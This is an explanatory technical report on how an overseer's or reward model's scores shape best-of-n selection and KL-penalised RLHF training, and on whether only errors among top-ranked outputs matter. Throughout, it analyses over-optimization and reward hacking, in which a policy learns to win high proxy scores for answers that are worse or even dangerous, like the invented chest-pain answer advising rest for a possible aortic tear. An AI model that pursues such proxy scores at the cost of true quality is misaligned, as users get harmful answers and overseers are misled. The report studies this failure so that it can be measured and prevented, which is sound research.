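# Does policy-gradient training depend only on an overseer's top-ranked outputs?

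## How an overseer's scores are used, and what the question means

Companies first train large language models to predict text, then shape how they answer in a stage called post-training. In much of post-training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a method for problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer.

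The overseer is whatever grades the outputs. It can be a person, a second language model acting as judge, an automatic checker, or a reward model, which is a network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers by itself. None of these is perfect, not even automatic checkers for maths and code. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a maths checker usually ignores the intermediate steps and that unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

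Every overseer makes mistakes, so choosing between two of them requires deciding which mistakes to count. One view is that only mistakes among the best outputs matter. Whether that is right depends on how selection and training use the scores.

### Six answers and an imperfect overseer

Suppose a user writes that his 68-year-old father has woken with a sudden tearing pain in the chest that runs through to his back, and asks what it could be and what to do. The most alarming possibility is an aortic dissection, an emergency in which the wall of the body's main artery tears. The model writes six answers, and an overseer scores each from 0 to 10. The last column shows the scores a perfect overseer would give. All the numbers are invented.

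| Answer | Content | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long, confident, neatly laid out; a pulled muscle as the cause, rest as the advice | 9 | 1 |
| B | Aortic dissection as the likely cause, call an ambulance, what to tell the crew | 8 | 9 |
| C | Heart attack as the likely cause, call an ambulance | 7 | 7 |
| D | See a doctor today | 5 | 4 |
| E | Three blunt lines: possible aortic tear, ambulance now, no aspirin | 4 | 10 |
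| F | General remarks on chest pain, no advice | 3 | 2 |

The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns each situation a probability distribution over actions. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole answer, which usually gets a single score, as Lambert notes. For a given prompt, the policy therefore assigns a probability to each answer the model might write. The reference policy is the model as it was before the current round of training.

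The score the overseer gives is the proxy score (many papers say proxy reward). True quality is the score a perfect overseer would give, which papers also call gold or ground-truth reward. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the perfect overseer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on those labels, served as the imperfect overseers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in. In experiments like these, "true quality" means the stand-in's score, so the results show how an imperfect overseer differs from a better one, but are less informative about people.

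Overseers use different scales, so it helps to have a common one. An output's score rank is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that get a lower proxy score, from 0 for the lowest-scoring output to 1 for the highest-scoring. It doesn't depend on the output's true quality. If 95 percent of the reference policy's answers to this question score below 8, then answer B has a score rank of 0.95.

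### Picking a winner, or changing the model

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers, the overseer scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest proxy score. With the six answers above, the user sees A. This doesn't change the model. Lambert stresses that best-of-n is a sampling technique, which uses extra computation when someone asks a question. The other answers' scores matter only in that they are lower than the selected answer's. The larger n is, the higher the selected answer tends to rank among all the answers the model could write.

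Policy-gradient training changes the model, and it does so in a loop. The policy writes a batch of answers and the overseer scores them. The algorithm then turns each score into an advantage by subtracting a baseline, roughly the score this policy could expect on this prompt. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Then the altered policy writes a new batch and the loop starts again. In symbols, each step moves the parameters along an estimate of

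$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π(y | x) the probability that the policy writes y, and A(y) the advantage. The gradient points in the direction that makes y more likely. The average runs over the policy's own answers, so in practice an answer that never turns up in a batch has no direct say in the update.

In the running case, the six proxy scores average 6. With that average as the baseline, the advantages of A to F are +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3. The update most strongly favours the dangerous answer A and makes E, the best of the six, less likely.

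This report refers repeatedly to two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns a separate estimate of the expected score to use as its baseline, and it clips updates to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes its baseline from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt, much as in the calculation above. It usually also divides the difference between each score and the baseline by a measure of the group's spread.

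### The KL penalty and over-optimization

Left alone, the loop raises the proxy score by whatever means raise it, including means that have nothing to do with quality. Developers therefore often charge the policy for drifting. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. Training then maximizes

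$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\text{proxy score}(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term averages, over the answers the current policy writes, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. An answer that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference policy did contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue the score. Aouad and colleagues state the same idea as a budget, a fixed amount of divergence that the policy may spend.

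The penalty is common, but Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now leave it out. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their reinforcement-learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself. Any argument that relies on a positive β therefore applies to only part of current practice.

The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy still gets high scores from the overseer on new prompts, because it has learned what the overseer rewards, but the overseer rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the overseer of the chest-pain answers gives higher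 scores to long answers with a confident tone. Early in training this may do little harm, because some long, confident answers are like B. Later the policy may learn that long, confident answers score well even without the diagnosis, and write more answers like A.

### The case for looking only at the top

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the top-focused view. It argues that post-training depends on how well the overseer can tell excellent responses from merely great ones. This is plausible because best-of-n shows the user only the highest-scoring answer, and training shifts probability towards answers that score well. A model late in training should therefore seldom write anything like F, so it hardly seems to matter whether the overseer gave F a 3 or a 1. If so, the sensible way to judge an overseer is top-focused scoring, which counts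 only its accuracy on the best outputs.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines ranking accuracy, the usual measure, as the share of pairs of outputs that the overseer puts in the right order. Every pair counts equally, so putting D and F in the wrong order lowers accuracy as much as putting B and E in the wrong order. In the running case, the overseer gets 7 of the 15 pairs right, slightly worse than chance, although it puts B, C, D and F in perfect order. All eight errors involve the other two outputs, but the accuracy figure doesn't show where in the ranking those two are.

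The question appeals to people who test overseers on open-ended work partly because expert grading is expensive. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers graded outputs on 30 tasks, by rubric and by pairwise comparison. This took them about 242 hours, which the study values at $48,500, or about $1,600 a task. Other kinds of work can be slower to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, one expert comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, and a cheaper automatic grader came close, agreeing with them 66 percent of the time. But that 66 percent is an average over all the comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the grader's errors fell among the best deliverables or the worst.

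Accuracy is also hard to define when a task has no answer key. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise work that people find hard to judge. Its early experiments with debate measured how much the method improved a judge's accuracy, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) recounts, which is straightforward when one option is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) bases its framework on multiple-choice questions and acknowledges that open-ended problems that don't fit this format would need new measures. Free-form answers are only better or worse than one another, so someone has to choose which comparisons to collect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers carefully selecting and training judges for such tasks, but predicts that the gains will be insufficient because human judgement is itself limited.

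Random sampling uses labels inefficiently if only the top-ranked answers matter. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the reference policy rarely writes very good answers. In a random sample of 100 answers, about five will come from the best 5 percent, and those five make only 10 of the sample's 4,950 pairs. An evaluator who accepts the top-focused view would put nearly all the labels on pairs like those 10, and would learn far more about the overseer from the same number of labels. This gain depends on the unexamined errors having no effect on the trained model.

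### Three things "depends only on the top" could mean

"Depends only on top-ranked outputs" can mean that only the scores of those outputs enter the update. One can settle whether this is true by reading the formula for the advantage, without a theory of what policy training eventually produces.

The question can also be about the speed and path of training. An error in the overseer's scores might not change the policy that training eventually reaches, but it might delay reaching it or cause a long period of mediocre answers along the way. Razin and colleagues study this directly by asking how long training takes to raise true quality by a given amount. Shang and colleagues classify an overseer's errors by how they affect the rise in true quality during training.

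Or it can be a claim about the end point, the policy that training would reach if it ran until nothing more changed. Zhang and colleagues' theory makes this kind of claim. They write down the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-penalised objective and ask how errors in different parts of the ranking change it, without considering how training reaches that policy.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. Two overseers could produce different updates at every step and still bring the policy to the same end point. They could also share an end point that the policy reaches in a thousand steps with one overseer and a hundred thousand with the other, and a developer who can run only two thousand steps would get very different models from the two. So even a sound theorem about the end point does not justify ignoring the lower ranks in a run that stops early. The fact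 that every score enters the update does not refute the top-focused view either, since the effects of low-ranked errors might disappear by the end of training.

### Which top?

"Top" is also ambiguous. It can mean the outputs the overseer ranks highest or the outputs that are truly best, and these are the same only when the overseer is good. In the running example, the overseer ranks A and B highest, but the truly best two are E and B.

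Suppose an expert has time to check only two answers. If she checks the two the overseer scored highest, she sees that A would send a man with a possible aortic tear back to bed and marks the overseer down for it, but she never sees E. If she is instead given the two truly best answers and looks up their proxy scores, she finds that the overseer gave E only a 4, but she misses A, the most dangerous mistake of the six. Shang and colleagues count both as reward errors, since their term covers any output on which proxy score and true quality disagree. The error on A leads to a bad answer being shown to the user or reinforced in training, whereas the error on E leads to a good answer being discarded.

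Errors like the one on A are to be expected even from an overseer with no weakness for length or tone, because picking the highest score also picks the luckiest. Gao and colleagues discuss this under the name regressional Goodhart. Take the proxy score to be true quality plus independent noise that averages zero, and let both follow a normal distribution. An output's expected advantage in true quality over the average is then its advantage in proxy score multiplied by

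$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality and the noise in the overseer's scores have equal variance, an output that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. The same noise lowers the rank of some excellent outputs, so checking only the top-ranked outputs will miss them.

Checking the overseer's top-ranked outputs also takes less work than checking the truly best ones, because the scores already identify them and an expert need only grade a handful. Finding the truly best outputs requires either searching through everything the overseer marked low or bringing in excellent answers from outside. Zhang and colleagues, who define their high-reward region by true quality, obtain answers from stronger models. But such answers may look quite unlike what the policy writes, and Razin and colleagues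 warn that accuracy on other models' outputs can mislead for that reason. An evaluator short of expert time will therefore tend to check the overseer's top-ranked outputs, and that check cannot find an answer like E.

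## Best-of-n selection: how much each rank counts

In best-of-n selection, the weight of each score rank follows from a short calculation. If the reference policy writes an answer at random, that answer's score rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that one answer ranks below u is therefore u, and the chance that all n do is uⁿ. The user sees the highest-ranked of the n, so uⁿ is also the chance that the user sees an answer ranked below u. Differentiating gives the weight on each rank:

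$$w_n(u)=n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the best-of-n distribution this way, from the maximum of n uniform draws. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) writes the same weight as the factor by which selection multiplies each answer's original probability. At n = 4, selection makes the top answer four times as likely as before and the median answer half as likely.

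A pick falls outside the top tenth only when all n answers do, so the share of picks from the top tenth is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table gives this share and related quantities, including the KL divergence, whose formula is below.

| n | Picks from the top tenth | Picks from the bottom half | Average score rank of the pick | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.19 |
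| 4 | 34% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 57% | 0.4% | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.002% | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 99.9% | almost none | 0.98 | 3.17 |

The pick's average score rank is n/(n+1). This is also the chance that the overseer prefers the pick to one fresh answer from the reference policy, because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest and n of them were candidates for selection. The average rank measures only how well selection satisfies the overseer.

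OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. However, the share of picks from the top 1/n is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 63 percent as n grows, so for large n about 37 percent of picks come from lower down.

### How far selection moves the distribution

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the picks, which works out as

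$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

A rule that always chose from the top 1/n would have a divergence of log n. The subtracted term, which is always less than 1, accounts for picks from below the top 1/n. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, selection is a weak way to apply optimization pressure. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

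The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and no two answers tie. Real models don't meet these conditions, because they can write only finitely many answers of a given length and they answer some prompts the same way again and again. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound in such cases, although many papers had treated it as an equality. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

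The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the model hardly ever writes the same answer twice in one draw. This usually holds for essays. It fails for a question like "What is the capital of France?", for which Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20. A pass/fail checker causes a similar problem, because increasing n changes nothing once nearly every draw contains an answer that passes.

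Where the formula does hold, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n's win rate was less than one percentage point below the highest possible for the same divergence.

### The order of the losers

Within a single draw, neither the order of the losing answers nor the size of the winner's lead affects which answer the user sees. If the draw contains all six chest-pain answers, the user would still see A if the overseer reordered C, D, E and F or gave them all zero. Top-focused scoring therefore suits best-of-n selection well.

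It also means that an overseer only needs to rank outputs in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate overseer, which ranks every set of candidates by true quality, is optimal for best-of-n with any policy and any n. It picks the best candidate in every draw, so no other overseer can do better on average. They contrast this with policy-gradient training, where perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee fast progress.

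But an overseer judges many draws, and an answer that loses one can win another. Suppose each draw contains only two of the six answers, which gives 15 possible pairs. A wins five of them, B four, C three, D two and E one. The overseer's mistake of ranking D above E didn't matter when all six were present, but now it decides one pair in 15. In that pair, the user sees D, "see a doctor today", instead of E, the best answer of the six. The picks' true quality averages 5.33, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected from a random answer. Swapping only D and E in the ranking would raise the average to 5.73. Correcting one error in the lower half of the ranking therefore turns selection from slightly harmful into slightly useful, even though A is still at the top. Once n reaches 4, the same correction has no effect, because neither D nor E can win.

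### An overseer that is right only at the top

A more extreme case shows how large n must be before top-focused scoring is safe. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The overseer ranks the best tenth of outputs above the rest and in the correct order, but it ranks the other nine tenths exactly backwards, so an output of quality 0.89 scores lower than one of quality 0.01. Top-focused scoring would give this overseer a perfect score, whether the evaluator checked the outputs the overseer ranks highest or the ones that are truly best. Its ordinary ranking accuracy would be 19 percent, because it misorders the 81 percent of pairs in which both outputs fall below the top tenth.

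To find the average true quality of its picks, multiply the true quality at each score rank by the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ and add up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same device, with true reward as a function of the proxy score, to locate the n beyond which more draws do harm. Here the sum comes to

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n-1}{n+1}\,0.9^{\,n+1}$$

The term n/(n+1) is what a perfect overseer would achieve, and the rest is the loss from the reversed ranking. The table compares this overseer with one that has the opposite fault. The second overseer ranks all outputs correctly except the worst 1 percent, which it puts at the top, much as the overseer in the running case does with answer A. Its ranking accuracy is 98 percent.

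| n | Right on the top tenth, reversed below | Worst 1% on top, otherwise right | Perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

With the reversed overseer, best-of-2 and best-of-4 are worse than no selection, and selection begins to help only at n = 6. This is because small draws often contain nothing from the top tenth. At n = 8 this happens 43 percent of the time, and the overseer then returns the worst of the eight outputs, whose average quality is 0.1. At n = 16, nearly one draw in five still misses the top tenth. By n = 64 almost none do, so the overseer's errors below the top tenth have practically no effect.

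The overseer with 98 percent accuracy improves until about n = 9 and then gets worse, because a larger draw is more likely to include one of the terrible outputs that this overseer ranks on top. Ranking the two overseers by ordinary accuracy therefore gives the right order up to n = 16 and the wrong order after that. As with answer A, an evaluator would find the fault only by checking the outputs the overseer scores highest.

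*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), finds a similar division between small and large n for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Going from one draw to two raises the share of correct picks exactly when the overseer's pairwise accuracy is above 50%, meaning that a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random incorrect one. When n is large, only the highest scores among correct answers and among incorrect answers matter. An overseer can therefore favour correct answers on average and still fail at large n if its scores for incorrect answers are more spread out.

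If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then n* is about 7. If the average gap is 2 points instead, n* is about 3,000. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the safe range for n can differ enormously between overseers that look fairly similar on average.

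Yano and colleagues also used six reward models to score real answers, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairings of a maths or coding problem with a model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This combination makes selection improve and then deteriorate as n grows. The results are decent evidence that the top of an overseer's ranking deserves extra scrutiny when n is large. They cover only problems with a definite right answer, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

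The opposite fault, being reliable at the top and poor lower down, can come from how developers train reward models. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study training sets that pair the best of N answers with a rejected one. A larger N makes each comparison clearer but concentrates the chosen answers at the top, leaving few comparisons among middling answers. They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are plentiful. With limited data and a large N, the reward model would probably rank middling answers imprecisely, though its ranking would be far from completely reversed.

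### Training on the picks

Drawing n answers for every question takes a lot of compute, so some developers fine-tune the model to imitate its own best-of-n picks. In the simplest version, training raises the probability of each winning answer and discards the rest, which become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. If the model learned to imitate the picks perfectly, its new distribution would have exactly the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹.

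Repeating the procedure concentrates training on the top-ranked outputs. Best-of-4 selection from a model that already imitates best-of-4 gives the same distribution as best-of-16 from the original model, since (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶. With the overseer that is right only on the top tenth, average quality would fall from 0.50 to 0.45 after the first round, then rise to 0.79 after the second.

Training only on the top-scoring answer in each draw also wastes information. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, and found that this approach brought only a marginal improvement. Training on the lowest-scoring answer as well, as an example of what to avoid, worked much better. They used one reward model as the ground truth throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of an overseer's mistakes.

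When training also uses the lowest-scoring answers, mistakes at the bottom of the ranking affect it directly. With n = 8, the overseer that ranks the top tenth correctly and the rest in reverse would select answers with an average true quality of 0.59 as the best and answers averaging 0.79 as the ones to avoid.

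## Where KL-penalised training ends: the strongest case for the top

Policy-gradient training uses the score of every answer in a batch, including the worst. Someone who favours top-focused scoring can accept this and still argue that only the top matters in the end. The argument goes:

1. Training with a KL penalty reaches the policy that maximizes the expected proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.
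2. That policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/β), up to a constant.
3. This factor grows so fast that high-scoring outputs get nearly all the probability.
4. So only the overseer's errors among high-scoring outputs affect the trained model.

Suppose that training reaches the optimum, although real runs may stop well short of it. A short proof then gives the exponential factor. The rest of the argument depends on how small β is and on what counts as an error among high-scoring outputs.

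### Why the weights are exponential

Write s(y) for the proxy score of output y, and let Z be the average of exp(s/β) over the reference policy's outputs. Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) rewrites the score as β times the logarithm of exp(s/β), so that it fits inside the same logarithm as the KL term:

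$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s/\beta}}{\pi}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference policy writes each of the six chest-pain answers equally often, and β is 1 on the overseer's ten-point scale. Each extra point of score then multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7. The optimal policy writes A 65 percent of the time, B 24 percent and C 9 percent, while D, E and F together make up less than 2 percent. Average true quality falls from 5.5 to 3.5. The top-focused view is right in this example. If the overseer had given the dangerous answer A a 2 instead of a 9, average quality would have risen to 8.3. Swapping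 the scores of D and E, which turned best-of-2 from harmful to useful, only raises the average from 3.5 to 3.6.

GRPO in its original form has a different end point. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the policies at which GRPO stops changing, leaving clipping aside. They find that its penalty effectively acts as the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and that dividing by the group's spread changes the objective too. Setting the gradient to zero gives

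$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta}$$

where A(y) is the advantage that y would get on average in a group from the final policy. The better answers still gain, but the poor ones fade much more slowly. With β at 0.04, the default in a popular training library, an answer with an average advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability, or about 4 percent. An exponential factor exp(A/β) would leave it about one part in 70 billion. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO recovers the exponential form if developers use the ordinary KL penalty and stop dividing by the spread.

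### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang and colleagues start from the exponential optimum and add two assumptions. The first is that true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's outputs, so an output of quality 0.8 is better than 80 percent of them. The second is that a fixed function f maps each true quality to one proxy score, which is the overseer's score, and that these scores are also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An output's proxy score therefore equals its score rank.

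Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β. This makes comparisons fair, because two overseers with the same β move the policy equally far. The theorem gives the trained policy's true quality as a weighted average over proxy scores:

$$\int_0^1 w_\beta(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w_\beta(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the outputs with proxy score u. The weight w_β(u) replaces the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ from the best-of-n calculation.

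The formula also gives the loss when the overseer mistakenly swaps two outputs with neighbouring scores. The loss depends on how steeply the weight rises between them, so it is exp(1/β) times as large for a swap at the very top as for the same swap at the very bottom. This ratio is only 2.7 at β = 1, but it is 148 at β = 0.2 and about 485 million at β = 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues plot win rate against KL divergence for overseers that reverse part of the ranking. An overseer that ranks only the top 10 percent correctly comes close to the perfect overseer's curve at moderate KL. With the top 40 percent correct, the curve is near-optimal throughout. Within the model, the 40 percent result holds however the other 60 percent are ordered, because completely reversing them is the worst case and the loss is still below 0.05 at every β by the formula.

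### How small β has to be

The 10 percent result depends much more on β. It comes from the overseer in the best-of-n calculations that ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the order of the rest. The table applies the theorem's formula to this overseer, to the other two from those calculations, and to a new one that reverses the top tenth and ranks the rest correctly.

| β | KL (nats) | Weight on the top tenth | Right on the top tenth, reversed below | Top tenth reversed, right below | Worst 1% on top, otherwise right | Perfect overseer |
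|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 40% | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 86% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

An untrained policy would average 0.50. At β = 1 and β = 0.2, training with the overseer that is right only on the top tenth makes the model slightly worse than that, although a perfect overseer would have raised its average to 0.81 at β = 0.2. Training breaks even at a β of about 0.19, where the KL divergence is 0.7 nats. The claim that high-scoring outputs get nearly all the weight therefore becomes true only with heavier training, somewhere between 1 and 3 nats.

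These figures don't depend much on the assumption of uniform scores. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution instead, the exponential weight shifts the whole distribution upwards without changing its shape. The top tenth then holds 16, 44 and 76 percent of the weight at the first three KL values in the table.

Many real runs go further than 3 nats. OpenAI's summarization models could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality fell. At that point, the uniform model puts 86 percent of the weight on roughly the best-scoring 1 in 30,000 of the reference policy's outputs. This supports the top-focused view, but with a "top" far smaller than the top tenth. An evaluator who samples a hundred answers from the reference policy will almost certainly see none of these outputs.

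### When the penalty is strong

For large β there is a simple approximation to what the overseer contributes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why training makes models agree more often with users' false beliefs. They prove an identity that holds for any measurable property of an output, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has the version for true quality. With q for true quality, the gain from training is

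$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(q,\,e^{s/\beta}\big)}{Z}\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(q,s)}{\beta}$$

When β is large compared with the differences between scores, the gain is approximately proportional to the covariance between proxy score and true quality over all of the reference policy's outputs. Swapping two neighbouring outputs then reduces the gain by the same amount anywhere in the ranking.

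The approximation is already good at β = 1 in the uniform model. For a perfect overseer, the covariance is 0.083, which gives a predicted average quality of 0.583, and the exact figure is 0.582. For the overseer that is right only on the top tenth, the covariance is −0.038, which gives a prediction of 0.462 against an exact 0.469. This overseer's errors on the other nine tenths outweigh its accuracy on the best outputs.

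Across the six chest-pain answers, the covariance between proxy score and true quality is −0.33, so training with a strong KL penalty would make the model slightly worse. Each answer's contribution to the covariance is its distance from the average score multiplied by its distance from the average quality. A and E, the two answers the overseer gets badly wrong, contribute −13.5 and −9. The largest positive contribution, 10.5, comes from F, which has the lowest proxy score and the second-lowest true quality. B contributes 7. Swapping the scores of D and E raises the covariance to 0.67. At β = 1, the same swap had almost no effect.

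*Steered Not Stirred* also measures how far a policy trained on the overseer's scores ends up from one trained on true quality. Under a strong penalty, the KL divergence between them is approximately the variance of the overseer's error divided by 2β². This variance also covers all the reference policy's outputs, with no extra weight on the best.

A more general form of the covariance result connects the two regimes. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the fact that, as the exponential weighting gets stronger, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. For true quality this reads

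$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(q,s)$$

where π_β is the optimal policy at that β. The covariance now runs over what the optimal policy writes, so it involves the whole distribution when the penalty is strong and mostly the top when it is weak. The average proxy score always rises, because its rate of change is the variance of the score. Over-optimization begins when the covariance with true quality turns negative.

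For all three faulty overseers in the table, this covariance changes sign along the way. With the overseer that is right only on the top tenth, true quality falls until β is about 0.4 and then climbs. With the one that puts the worst 1 percent on top, true quality climbs to about 0.82 at β = 0.095 and then falls. With the one that reverses the top tenth, true quality peaks at about 0.925 near β = 0.04 and then falls slightly, towards 0.9. Someone who measured any of these overseers' covariance only on the reference policy's outputs would correctly predict whether true quality rises or falls at first, but would be wrong about its eventual direction.

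### Keeping bad outputs out of the top

Zhang and colleagues describe the crucial skill as telling excellent responses from great ones. Their formula weights outputs exponentially by proxy score, so the true quality of whatever the overseer ranks highest also matters. As β shrinks, average quality approaches f⁻¹(1), the quality of the output with the highest proxy score.

An overseer that reverses the order of the top tenth of outputs gets every comparison among them wrong, yet the trained model's quality tends to 0.9, a loss of at most a tenth of the scale. An overseer that promotes the worst 1 percent to the top still orders the truly excellent outputs perfectly, but the model's quality eventually falls to almost nothing. An evaluator who tested both on pairs of truly excellent answers would prefer the second overseer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking high-quality outputs accurately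 is sufficient to guide training. This isn't true in general, but it holds for the overseers they plot, because when those overseers rank the top correctly, they also keep worse outputs out of it.

The reverse mistake does little harm in this model. If the overseer moved the best 1 percent of outputs to the bottom and shifted the rest up, average quality at β = 0.05 would drop by only 0.01, whereas promoting the worst 1 percent lowers it by 0.17. The loss is small because the uniform distribution always contains other outputs nearly as good as the lost ones. It can be larger in the chest-pain case, where the overseer ranks E too low and only B is nearly as good. Still, overrating a bad output, as the overseer does with A, is usually more dangerous in a heavily trained model than underrating a good one.

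The assumption that each level of quality gets exactly one score hides another way into the top. Real overseers give different scores to equally good outputs. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out what happens when the score is αq + (1−α)S, where S is some irrelevant feature that the overseer rewards. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of outputs of quality q by

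$$e^{\alpha q/\beta}\;\times\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(1-\alpha)S/\beta}\,\big|\,q\big]$$

The first factor gives more weight to higher quality levels. The second gives more weight to whichever quality level contains outputs with unusually high values of S, and it can outweigh the first as β shrinks. A quality level can therefore gain weight just because the overseer's scores vary more there.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example of this. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overseer scores outputs exactly right, except that it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when quality is between −1 and 1. It is therefore perfect on excellent outputs and unbiased at every level of quality, but a very high score is still far more likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error than from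 an outstanding one. At β = 1/3, a perfect overseer would raise average quality to 3, whereas this one raises it to about 0.63.

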